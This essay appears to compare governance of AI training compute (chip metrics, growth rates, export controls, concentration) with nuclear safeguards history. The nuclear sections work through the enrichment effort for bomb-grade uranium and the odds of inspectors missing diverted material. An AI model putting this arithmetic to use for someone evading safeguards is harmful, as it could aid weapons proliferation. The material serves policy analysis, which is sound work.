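# Governing the rapid growth of dual-use AI training capacity

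## What training capacity is, how fast it grows and why it is dual-use

Training capacity is the stock of chips, data centres and electric power that lets a company or state carry out large AI training runs. It is growing several-fold a year, and a few American companies own most of it. Hardware that trains a commercial chatbot can also train a model for an army, or for someone who intends harm on a very large scale. Export-control lawyers call goods dual-use when they have both civilian uses and military or seriously harmful ones. Governments have tried to influence who gets this capacity and on what terms, most visibly since October 2022, when the United States imposed export controls on advanced AI chips bound for China. Their three measures are safeguards against the diversion of chips, agreements that grant conditional access, and technical expertise inside the state.

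### Chips, clusters and models

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of multiplications and additions at the same time. Analysts usually state the capacity of AI chips in "H100-equivalents", after the H100 chip from the American company Nvidia. AI chips were developed from graphics processors. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) dates the start of the deep-learning era to around 2010–2012, when researchers began to train AI systems on graphics processors.

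Training a large model takes thousands of chips, wired together into a cluster that works on one job. Definitions of a cluster vary. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, count a system only if it is on one campus and has at least 1% of the performance of the leading system of its day. Sastry and colleagues count any computing power that works as a single system, even if its parts are in different places. These definitions may give increasingly different results, because companies that cannot get enough electricity at one site can split a training run across several.

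In a training run, the cluster processes a huge amount of data and adjusts the model's internal numbers a little at each step to improve its output. The final numbers are the model weights. Running the finished model, to answer a question or write a program, is called inference. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the computing power that training took, but a service with millions of users uses many chips for inference, often the same types used for training.

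Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them like any other file and run the model without retraining it. Chip controls therefore have most of their effect before and during training. If the weights leak, chip controls can only limit how many copies of the model the new holder runs at once.

### How to count it

Training compute is the total number of calculations that go into training a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total follows from four quantities:

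training compute (FLOP) = number of chips × peak speed (FLOP per second) × utilisation × time (seconds)

Peak speed is the most computation a chip can do in a second. Utilisation is the share of that peak a chip reaches in practice. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Pilz and colleagues assume 40% utilisation.

Take 10,000 H100s that run for 90 days. The *Computing Power Glossary* gives the chip's peak as 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, where each number takes up sixteen binary digits. That agrees with the figure of 2.0 × 10^20 FLOP per second which Pilz and colleagues give for a cluster of 200,000 chips of this generation. Ninety days are 7,776,000 seconds, so:

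10,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

Using more chips, running them for longer or raising their utilisation can each make up for a decrease in another of these factors. For example, 5,000 chips at 40% utilisation do as much computation in 180 days as 10,000 of the same chips at 50% utilisation do in 72. An official who knows only how many chips a company owns can work out the most computation it could have used for training in a given period, but not how much it did use.

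US export rules rate each chip before it is used by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the operation. The H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The formula includes bit length because chips run faster on shorter numbers. A chip that does twice as many operations per second at 8 bits as at 16 gets the same score either way. Chipmakers often advertise a "sparse" speed, which assumes that the chip can skip part of the work and is typically double the ordinary speed used in this calculation.

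TPP can also measure whole shipments. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, used it to set an annual allowance. Under the February 2025 text of its *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)*, exporters could send up to 26,900,000 TPP a year to one final recipient, which comes to 1,700 H100s. At 40% utilisation, 1,700 H100s would need about 530 days to do the computation that 10,000 do in 90 days. This allowance is an example of a compute threshold, an amount of chips or training FLOP above which a legal duty or a ban applies.

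### How fast it grows

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research organisation Epoch AI updated on 5 November 2026. The 90% confidence interval for this growth is fourfold to sixfold a year. At the fivefold rate, training compute doubles every 5.2 months, and the total increase since 2020 is roughly 10,000-fold.

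Training compute has grown because developers use more chips, faster chips and longer training runs. Pilz and colleagues found that in leading AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025, the number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew by a factor of 1.6 a year. Total performance therefore grew about 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. The performance of company-owned supercomputers grew faster, about threefold a year when measured in each chip's fastest number format. Training runs also became longer by a factor of 1.4 a year, and 3.0 × 1.4 gives the 4.2-fold yearly growth in training compute that an earlier analysis had measured for 2018–2024.

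Epoch AI expects frontier training runs to stop getting longer around 2027, when they reach about nine months. It argues that longer runs make poor economic sense because a developer who waits can start later with better hardware and methods. After that, growth in training compute will either slow or have to come from more chips. If it comes from more chips, the number of chips will be a better guide to training than it is now.

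The largest sites have grown even faster in the last two years. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The table lists Epoch's record holders from September 2024 to May 2026, and its last row shows the largest site on the November dashboard.

| Date | Site | Owner | Capacity in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI (then xAI) | 100,000 |
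| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI (then xAI) | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 470,000 |
| February 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 490,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 760,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,500,000 |

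If all of Colossus 2 worked on one training run for 90 days at 40% utilisation, it would perform about 4.6 × 10^27 FLOP. This is an upper limit, because operators usually divide a site among many jobs. Pilz and colleagues found that between 2019 and 2025 the largest company-owned machines had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs needed.

Power demand has risen with the chips. In January 2019, Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory needed the most power of the ten leading systems, at 13 megawatts (MW). By March 2025, Colossus needed about 300 MW, as much as 250,000 American households. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranks New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic, first in November 2026 at about 1,037 MW, and Colossus 2 second at about 946 MW. The city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. The order of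 the top two is uncertain because Epoch AI expects its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value only about 80% of the time.

Pilz and colleagues projected that, if the trends held, the leading system of June 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and need nine gigawatts of power. They judged power to be the constraint most likely to slow growth. So far, construction plans are keeping pace with the trend. Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, the largest site that Epoch AI tracks, should reach about 2,263 MW for its computing hardware in 2028, or about 2,700 MW with cooling and other overheads. Doubling every year from 300 MW in March 2025 would give 2,400 MW in March 2028.

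Global AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, reaching 17.1 million H100-equivalents, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The capacity of the chips sold each quarter is growing more slowly than before. It grew by a factor of roughly six in 2023 and has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to the Epoch AI dashboard.

Apart from the speed of the H100, nearly all of these numbers are outsiders' estimates, based on company announcements, sales data, building permits and satellite images. The estimates are least reliable for the newest models. The largest run on Epoch AI's list of known training runs is Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. There is no known public estimate for the 2026 frontier models whose developers have not released the weights.

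### Who holds it

The United States has most of the world's capacity and China is a distant second, but the size of the gap depends on the method. Pilz and colleagues counted known systems by location and gave the United States about 75% of total performance in March 2025 and China 15%, though their dataset covers only 10–20% of what exists. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports a count based on customs records and domestic production, in which 72% of all AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The two results roughly agree, even though the methods miss different things.

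The Chinese figure is less certain. Using Epoch AI's data, the Federal Reserve (2026) treats its Chinese numbers as lower bounds because coverage is limited and information about China's computing infrastructure is hard to obtain.

The choice of unit can also change the measured gap between countries. In figures from Pilz and colleagues, the American total is 7.7 times the Chinese one in H100-equivalents (850,000 against 110,000) but only 4.8 times in 16-bit operations per second (9.1 × 10^20 against 1.9 × 10^20). The ratios differ because H100-equivalents are based on the fastest number format that a chip supports, so a chip without a fast 8-bit mode scores lower than its 16-bit speed would suggest. Pilz and colleagues write that the American total is almost nine times the Chinese one, but this appears to be a slip.

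Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. In the dataset of Pilz and colleagues, the private sector's share of AI supercomputing rose from under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025. A government that wants to know what a leading AI machine is doing now usually has to ask a company, whereas in 2019 it could often ask its own laboratory.

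### Civilian, military and harmful uses

The design of an AI chip does not limit it to one use. El Capitan, the largest publicly owned system that Pilz and colleagues know of, is at Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear-weapons laboratory. It has 22% of the performance of Colossus, which trains commercial models.

The United States justified its October 2022 export controls on military grounds. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) said that advanced chips and supercomputers improve data processing and analysis, including through AI, and that China was progressing rapidly towards exascale machines, which do a billion billion operations per second. It also created an end-use control, a licence requirement that depends on what the buyer will do with an item, for goods intended for a supercomputer in China. The Bureau's account of what the chips make possible is weaker evidence than purchase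 records would be, and it doesn't show how much computing power any army has bought for AI. Some military uses also need little computing power. Sastry and colleagues give specialised military AI as an example of a small-scale use that could pose major risks and that controls on large clusters would probably miss.

Evidence on catastrophic misuse is mixed, and stronger for cyberattacks than for biology. In September 2026 OpenAI rated its general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, the top level on the company's own risk scale. Outside tests are stronger evidence than such ratings, because a developer has commercial reasons to understate the danger of its product and perhaps occasionally to overstate it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body and one such outside tester, tested in 2026 how far AI models could get in attacks on computer networks.

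For biology, the best available design is a randomised trial, in which participants are randomly assigned to work with or without an AI model. One such trial, with 153 novices, found no significant effect on its primary endpoint, the main outcome the researchers had chosen in advance. This should lower confidence in claims that a chatbot turns a beginner into a capable laboratory worker. But a trial of this size can miss a moderate effect, and it provides little evidence about people who already have training or about later models.

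The case for controlling training capacity rests on its dual use rather than on a record of catastrophes. The same cluster can train useful models and dangerous ones, often a single model is both, and nobody can tell from the hardware what it will produce.

### Why compute is a practical point of control

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms, computing power and skilled people to combine them. Data, algorithms and model weights are easy to copy and share, but chips are physical objects. Sastry and colleagues, from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, argue for governing chips because large-scale computing is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is very concentrated. In an appendix, they compare chips with enriched uranium, to which a similar argument applies.

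Detection works well for large data centres. Epoch AI, a private organisation with no inspection powers, finds them through satellite images, permits and company statements, and can estimate their electrical power from the cooling equipment on the roof or beside the building. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, which gives a government time to notice it. Sites below 100 MW are much harder to find, and images of a building don't show what its chips are being used for.

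Chips are excludable, meaning that a supplier can refuse to provide them, whereas nobody can take back a published algorithm. Remote access weakens this control because it lets people use chips in someone else's data centre over a network. Many of the systems in Pilz and colleagues' dataset are available through cloud services, so their location does not show who uses them.

Sastry and colleagues say that computing power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified". This is fair for the chip alone, which can be measured by TPP, for example, but too optimistic for a country or a training run. A single dataset gave an American lead over China of either 4.8 or 7.7, and only the operator directly observes utilisation and time, two of the four factors in the compute formula.

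Concentration is the best-measured property of AI training capacity. Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, as Stanford HAI reports, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Very few companies make the machines that print the finest circuits. A rule that binds a handful of firms can therefore reach most of the market, but it can also give those firms and their governments a great deal of power over everyone else. Sastry and colleagues list this among the dangers of their own proposal, along with threats to privacy and leaks of commercial secrets. To limit these dangers, they propose leaving small-scale computing alone and periodically revisiting the list of controlled technologies.

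Another set of objections is that such control may not last. As methods improve, a given capability requires less compute, so a fixed threshold covers fewer of the systems it was meant to cover. Controls also give buyers a reason to smuggle, find loopholes or build their own supply chain. These objections count most against a permanent ban and less against a measure that aims to slow the spread of the most capable systems or let a government see who is building them, since the largest training runs still need very large clusters.

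### Three measures and five questions

Diversion means passing chips, or the computing power they provide, to an unauthorised user or use. Safeguards to deter or detect diversion include sales records, inspections, checks on a customer's identity and ownership, and technical methods for determining which country a chip is in. Without an access agreement, would-be buyers gain nothing by complying, so their incentive to evade the safeguards remains just as strong. The records these safeguards produce are also of little use unless someone can identify the false ones.

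An access agreement grants chips or computing power in return for stated conditions, such as promises not to resell them or give certain users access. Buyers who break the conditions risk losing what the agreement grants. But a promise is easy to break if nobody checks it, and the pressure to break it can be considerable. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. Drafters also need technical knowledge, because a limit in the wrong unit may allow far more training than they intended.

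A state with technical expertise has officials who can work out what a cluster is capable of, test a model and question a company's answers. Without a legal right to see records or enter sites, these officials know little more than a careful outsider with satellite images. They can also do little about what they find unless they have the power to suspend an agreement or refuse a licence.

Any scheme that combines these measures has to settle five things, and schemes as different as uranium inspection and a chip-export licence become comparable once each has answered them:

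1. What is counted: chips, TPP, training FLOP, power, or something else?
2. Who gets access, and on what terms?
3. How would a breach be detected?
4. What follows a breach?
5. Who has the skill to check?

Limits on training compute go out of date quickly because the largest training runs keep growing. At fivefold growth a year, the largest run would reach a limit set at ten times its current size in about 17 months, less time than it takes to build a gigawatt-scale data centre.

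## Uranium enrichment: how inspection, fuel supply and expertise were combined

Governments have combined inspection, conditional access and technical expertise for longer in uranium enrichment than in any other dual-use field. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body founded in 1957, checks what states do with their uranium, and supplier states attach conditions to the fuel and equipment they sell. Writers on AI governance often cite the IAEA as a model, but *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews critics of the analogy, many of whom consider the two technologies too different.

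Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material, in return for promised access to peaceful nuclear technology. The treaty's five recognised nuclear-weapon states voluntarily offer some of their civilian plants for inspection. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined and accept inspection only of particular items. The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

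### One plant, two products

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Most power reactors need fuel with 3–5% (Institute for Energy and Environmental Research, 2004), and weapon designers prefer more than 90% (Belfer Center, *The Iran War*). The IAEA classifies uranium at 20% or above as high-enriched uranium (HEU) and enriched uranium below 20% as low-enriched uranium (LEU).

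A centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more, which pushes the slightly heavier molecules containing uranium-238 towards the wall. One machine separates very little, so operators link hundreds or thousands in a cascade. They can produce weapons material by feeding the product of one cascade into another.

Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU):

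SWU = P × V(product) + T × V(tails) − F × V(feed)

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

P, T and F are the kilograms of product, tails (the depleted leftovers) and feed, and x is the share of uranium-235 in each.

A 1,000-megawatt reactor needs about 200 tonnes of uranium oxide a year, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Fuel Cycle Overview*. That oxide contains about 170 tonnes of uranium. If an enrichment plant enriches the uranium to 4.5% and leaves 0.3% uranium-235 in the tails, it makes 16.6 tonnes of fuel using about 103,000 separative work units (SWU). If it leaves only 0.25% in the tails, it makes more fuel from the same uranium but uses about 126,000 SWU. Both figures are close to the usual estimate of 100,000 to 120,000 SWU a year.

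The IAEA counts 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as enough for one bomb, which is 27.8 kg of uranium at 90% enrichment. Producing this from natural uranium, with 0.3% tails, takes about 5,400 separative work units. A plant built to fuel one reactor could therefore produce material for about 19 bombs a year.

A state that starts with reactor fuel has already done most of the enrichment work. It needs about 655 kg of 4.5% uranium and only 1,300 further SWU to produce the same 27.8 kg of HEU, if it accepts tails at the natural level. Starting from 60% uranium, it needs about 60 SWU, with 20% tails. These figures assume ideal cascades. Real operators lose material and need time to change the piping, and the state must still turn the HEU into a working weapon.

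IEER (2005) applied the same reasoning to a world with a thousand large reactors and estimated that one per cent of the enrichment capacity that fuels them could produce enough uranium for at least 175 weapons a year. The formula gives about 190.

An enrichment plant built only to supply weapons can be small. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) cites an estimate by the proliferation specialist Marvin Miller that a plant producing 5,000 SWU a year would hold about 1,000 centrifuges, cover some 500 square metres and draw less than 100 kilowatts. The gas inside is below atmospheric pressure, so a leak mostly lets air in and releases very little uranium. An intelligence agency looking for heat, power lines or traces in the air therefore has little to detect.

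### From declaration to material balance

A non-nuclear-weapon state under the NPT signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. It must run a national accounting system and tell the IAEA about a new plant as soon as it decides to build one. Full accounting starts when uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched. The plant's operator records every receipt, shipment and stocktaking, and the state reports these figures to the IAEA. Inspectors compare the reports with the plant's records and measure some of the material themselves.

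Inspectors also need to know how much material must go missing before it matters, and how quickly they must detect the loss. The IAEA's 2022 *Safeguards Glossary* defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount from which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". It also estimates how long a well-prepared state would need to turn each material into metal parts for a bomb. The detection times in the table's last column come from the glossary's 2001 edition. Inspectors may allow more time for detection in a state where they have found no sign of secret activities.

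| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or HEU as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Plutonium or HEU in unirradiated compounds | the same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or HEU in irradiated fuel | the same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 for LEU | 3–12 months | 1 year |

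Cochran, who wrote for the Natural Resources Defense Council, a US environmental group, thinks the IAEA's quantities for plutonium and HEU are about eight times too large. The group's estimates support this claim best for small weapons designed by skilled people. The group estimates that a 20-kiloton bomb designed by people with little skill would need 16 kg of HEU, only about a third less than the IAEA's figure.

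Cochran's criticism of the time limits is harder to answer. Los Alamos made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less, so 7–10 days is a realistic estimate for that work and a detection goal of one month is too slow. Even detection on the first day would leave diplomats very little time. He adds that limited resources and resistance from member states kept inspections less frequent than the goals required.

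At the end of each period, usually a year, accountants close the material balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The plant that fuels one reactor might start the year with 300 kg of uranium-235, receive 1,206 kg, ship 1,190 kg in product and tails, and find 313 kg at the final stocktaking. According to its records, it should have 316 kg, so 3 kg is missing. Some of it may be stuck to pipes, and some may never have existed, because every weighing and chemical analysis has an error.

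The IAEA expects an enrichment plant to close its material balance with a standard error of 0.2%. On 1,206 kg that is 2.4 kg, so a 3 kg gap is no reason for alarm. The gap is also far below the significant quantity of 75 kg.

The significant quantity stays the same however large the plant is, while the measurement error grows with the amount of material passing through. Suppose inspectors accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want a 90% chance of detecting a loss of 75 kg. The alarm threshold must then be 1.64 standard errors above zero, and 75 kg must be at least 1.28 standard errors above the threshold. The standard error can therefore be at most 75 / 2.93, or about 26 kg. If the standard error is 0.2% of the material passing through, a plant reaches that limit when it fuels about ten reactors.

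The largest commercial plants are big enough to fuel at least forty reactors. At a plant that fuels forty, the standard error is about 96 kg, which is more than the significant quantity. With the same alarm rule, inspectors would have about a one-in-five chance of noticing a 75 kg loss.

More frequent material balances each cover less material, but a state can respond by taking less each time. Repeated measurements average out random errors but not systematic ones, such as those from a badly calibrated scale.

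The problem is worse in plants that separate plutonium from used reactor fuel, where the expected error is 1% and the significant quantity is only 8 kg. Cochran calculated that a state could take one significant quantity without detection in about a month from a large plant, or in a year from a pilot plant.

A state can also take material and leave the books unchanged, and then only measurement finds the gap. The IAEA calculates how many containers to check with this formula:

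n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

N is the number of containers, β is the accepted chance of missing the diversion, and D is the number of containers a state would have to empty to obtain a significant quantity. A standard cylinder of 4.5% enriched uranium holds roughly 70 kg of uranium-235, so D is 2. To have a 90% chance of finding at least one empty cylinder among a hundred, inspectors must measure 69. For a 20% chance, they need to measure only 11. If the state instead takes a little from every cylinder, any cylinder inspectors measure will have some uranium missing, but they need a much more precise measurement to detect the loss.

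### The Hexapartite project and the closed halls

Material accounting cannot detect an operator who secretly brings in extra uranium, enriches it and takes it away again, however precise the measurements, because the declared material still balances. The operator could also change the piping between inspections to make highly enriched uranium (HEU). To see that, inspectors have to enter the centrifuge halls, but the companies regarded their centrifuge designs as their most valuable secret.

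*The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017), which draws on released American, British and German documents, found that governments and inspectorates argued about this for more than a decade. In November 1980, six countries with centrifuge technology began a joint project to settle the dispute: the United States, the United Kingdom, West Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Australia. The IAEA and Euratom, the European Community's nuclear inspectorate, also took part (Menzel, 1984, *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*).

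The participants did not agree on what safeguards were for. West Germany and Japan disputed the American view that NPT inspections should also deal with undeclared material. The British, Germans and Dutch, who ran a joint enrichment company, struggled to agree even among themselves. By late 1981 the British and Germans feared that the Dutch government would make its own arrangement with the inspectorates for the plant at Almelo. The negotiators made progress by working on specific technical measures and leaving the larger disagreement unresolved.

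The project ended on 4 February 1983 with a compromise called "limited frequency unannounced access". Inspectors do their regular accounting outside the cascade halls, where uranium enters and leaves the process. A few times a year they also demand entry to the halls at short notice, and the operator must admit them, in practice within about two hours. This gives the operator enough time to cover sensitive equipment but not to rebuild a cascade. Inside, inspectors look at the piping, measure radiation through the pipe walls, take samples and apply seals. The arrangement covers plants with a declared enrichment level of 5% or less.

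Companies also worried that a rival might get easier inspections. The project therefore called for inspections to apply equally to all holders of the technology, according to *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades*. Plant-by-plant negotiation took longer. In a video series by the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a former IAEA negotiator recalls working on the Hexapartite arrangements in 1985.

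Such visits are less likely to detect HEU production at a larger plant. Suppose inspectors come on twelve random days a year. If the one-reactor plant from the earlier example spends 19 days making a bomb's worth of HEU, the chance that at least one visit falls within that time is about 47%. A plant ten times as large needs about two days, and the chance drops to about 6%. Changing the piping before and after would add some days in both cases.

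Environmental sampling, which the IAEA introduced as a standard method in the mid-1990s, improved these odds considerably. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton, and laboratories measure the enrichment of single particles in the dust. HEU production leaves highly enriched particles behind, so inspectors no longer have to be there while it is happening. Miller, whom Cochran quotes, considered sampling a significant deterrent. But he pointed out that in 2005 the IAEA still could not verify a plant's true capacity, so an operator could make extra LEU after the inspectors had left and feed it to a secret plant.

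The joint European company delayed inspection at Almelo, but Walker thinks that shared control and carefully negotiated access were together worth more than a quicker agreement with the Dutch alone. Later inspection law also protects company secrets. The protocol published by the UK Government (2024) obliges the IAEA to take "every precaution to protect commercial, technological and industrial secrets" and to keep its activities to the necessary minimum.

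### Access in return for conditions

The United States was for many years the main supplier of nuclear technology. American companies cannot export reactors, major reactor parts or fuel to a country unless it has a "123 agreement" with the United States, named after Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954.

A non-nuclear-weapon state that signs a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States must accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material. It may not use American supplies for explosives, and it needs American consent before it enriches, reprocesses or transfers them. If it tests a nuclear device or breaks its safeguards agreement, the United States can stop supplying it and demand the return of earlier supplies. Congress reviews each cooperation agreement before it takes effect.

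The terms vary with politics. In its 2009 agreement, the United Arab Emirates gave up domestic enrichment and reprocessing. India obtained an agreement in 2008 even though it had tested nuclear weapons and remained outside the NPT, and Congress had to change the law to allow it. Such exceptions make it harder to persuade other buyers that the conditions are fixed. American leverage has also declined because Russia and others sell reactors, often without asking the buyer to renounce enrichment.

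Suppliers therefore tried to agree on common terms. In 1971, a committee of NPT members led by the Swiss expert Claude Zangger began listing equipment that states should export only under safeguards. After India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. One part of its guidelines covers nuclear plant and material, and another covers dual-use goods. Neither body is part of the IAEA, and each government enforces the lists through its own export licences.

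The United Kingdom, West Germany and the Netherlands took a different approach to access when they signed the Treaty of Almelo in 1970 to develop centrifuges together through the company Urenco. Each government has a veto on the joint committee that supervises the company, so none of them can sell the technology or use the joint plants for weapons on its own. Later treaties extended the arrangement to Urenco's plant in the United States and to a French partner. The American operator receives the centrifuges as "black boxes", which it may run but not open, so it obtains the enriched uranium without learning how to build the machines.

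A country can also do without an enrichment plant if it trusts its fuel supply. In 2010 the IAEA's Board of Governors, the 35 member states that oversee its work, approved a fuel bank to strengthen that trust. The bank opened at a metallurgical plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan, and received its uranium in 2019. It holds up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, roughly enough to fully load one large reactor. Donors gave about $150 million, including $50 million from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US foundation that used money from the investor Warren Buffett.

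A member state may buy from the bank at the market price if its supply has broken down and it cannot find fuel elsewhere. It must also have a comprehensive safeguards agreement and no unresolved safeguards case before the Board. No state is publicly known to have drawn on the bank, but this doesn't prove that it failed, because a reserve may reassure buyers without selling anything. Still, Iran kept enriching even though Russia already supplied the fuel for its Bushehr power reactor. Guaranteed fuel can persuade a country to forgo enrichment if its aim is cheap electricity, but probably not if it wants the option of a bomb or regards enrichment as a national right.

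### Replacing a generation of specialists

The IAEA depends heavily on its member states for technical expertise. It normally keeps professional staff for no more than about seven years, so it must recruit constantly. The US government has funded a technical support programme for IAEA inspectors since 1977, and Los Alamos National Laboratory has trained them to measure uranium and plutonium since around 1980.

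By the 2000s many American specialists, who had entered the field in the 1970s and 1980s, were close to retirement, and few young scientists were replacing them. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the US Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons and non-proliferation, reviewed the situation in 2007 and launched the Next Generation Safeguards Initiative in 2008. The initiative paid for training, new instruments, policy work, better inspection methods and laboratory facilities.

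The national laboratories hosted student interns and supported postdoctoral researchers. Texas A&M University produced online teaching material, and policy students could take a course in Monterey, California, with specialists from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Hundreds of students and young professionals went through these programmes. But attendance is weak evidence of lasting skill, because trainees can leave for industry and it takes years of work in real plants to become a good inspector.

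The clearest technical result is a monitor that American laboratories helped the IAEA develop. It measures gas pressure and gamma rays at a pipe and continuously calculates the enrichment. Inspectors first used it in January 2016 at Iran's Natanz plant, where it could operate only as long as Iran allowed. It could detect a rise above the permitted level much sooner than before, when inspectors had to wait for a sample to reach a laboratory.

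### Iraq and the limits of declared sites

Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted comprehensive safeguards. Inspectors visited its Tuwaitha nuclear centre about twice a year and found the declared material in order. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspection teams with much wider powers discovered a large weapons programme. Iraq had tried to enrich uranium with electromagnets and was also working on centrifuges. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors did not visit. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq had also planned to extract HEU from its safeguarded reactor fuel between two inspections.

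The IAEA had received no warning of the secret programme from the accounts of declared uranium. It had a legal right to ask for special inspections at other sites, but it lacked the information to choose one, and member states had never encouraged it to try. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) conclude that the most significant changes to the safeguards system came after 1991.

The IAEA started a reform programme in 1993 to check whether a state's declaration was complete as well as correct. North Korea gave it another reason that year by refusing a special inspection after samples contradicted its account of its plutonium. The reforms led to the Additional Protocol of 1997, a voluntary addition to the safeguards agreement. A state that adopts it also reports on uranium mines, fuel-cycle research, the manufacture of centrifuge parts and exports of nuclear equipment. Inspectors may visit more places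 at short notice and take samples there.

The IAEA can use this information to draw its "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in a state remains in peaceful use. It first did so in 1999. States with something to hide can decline the protocol.

### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked from 1972 to 1975 for a Dutch contractor of Urenco's Dutch partner. He had access to centrifuge designs and took copies home to Pakistan, where he led the enrichment programme that produced material for its bombs. He had already taken the designs when the six governments in the Hexapartite project were working out how much IAEA inspectors could see. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, the year the project ended, and an appeal court overturned the verdict in 1985 on procedural grounds.

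From the late 1980s Khan and his partners sold designs and parts to Iran, and later to Libya and North Korea. The network used workshops and trading companies in several countries, including Malaysia, Turkey, South Africa and Switzerland. A workshop could make a single tube or flange without knowing its purpose, and many items were not on the export lists. Intelligence services eventually tracked the trade, and in October 2003 a ship, the *BBC China*, was found carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya gave up its programme that December.

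The IAEA's accountants could not have caught Khan's network, because they count nuclear material and the network mostly traded in metal parts and drawings. Khan confessed on television, received a pardon and spent about five years under house arrest. The UN Security Council responded to the network in 2004 with Resolution 1540, which obliges every state to outlaw such trade and control its exports.

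### Iran: detection without enforcement

According to *Beyond the IR-1* (Voûte and Lincy, 2021), Iran built its programme on "illicit imports and domestic development since the late 1980s". Voûte and Lincy distinguish "breakout", the rapid production of weapons material with known centrifuges, from "sneakout", production at a secret site. An Iranian opposition group revealed the plant at Natanz in August 2002. The IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement in September 2005, and the Security Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006. Over those four years, Iran learned to run centrifuge cascades. It also began a second plant inside a mountain at Fordow, which Western leaders made public in 2009.

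The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* identifies Iran's centrifuge plants as the main source of international concern. A 2015 agreement with six powers limited Iran to about 5,060 working centrifuges at Natanz, an enrichment level of 3.67% and a stock of 300 kg of enriched uranium hexafluoride. Iran also applied the Additional Protocol and let inspectors monitor its centrifuge workshops. In return, it received sanctions relief. The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was staying within the limits.

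The United States left the agreement in 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 and started enriching to 60% that April. When the IAEA's Board censured it in June 2022, Iran announced more advanced centrifuges, as the Institute for Science and International Security's *Video Walk Through of Iran's New Interim Centrifuge Assembly Center* (2022) describes. It also removed IAEA cameras. By February 2025 Iran had installed about 20,600 centrifuges, though many were not enriching, according to the Institute's *Analysis of February 2025 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2025).

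Inspectors were still effective where Iran gave them access. During an unannounced visit to Fordow in January 2023, they found that Iran had connected two cascades in a way it had not declared. Their samples contained particles enriched to 83.7%, which Iran explained as an unintended fluctuation.

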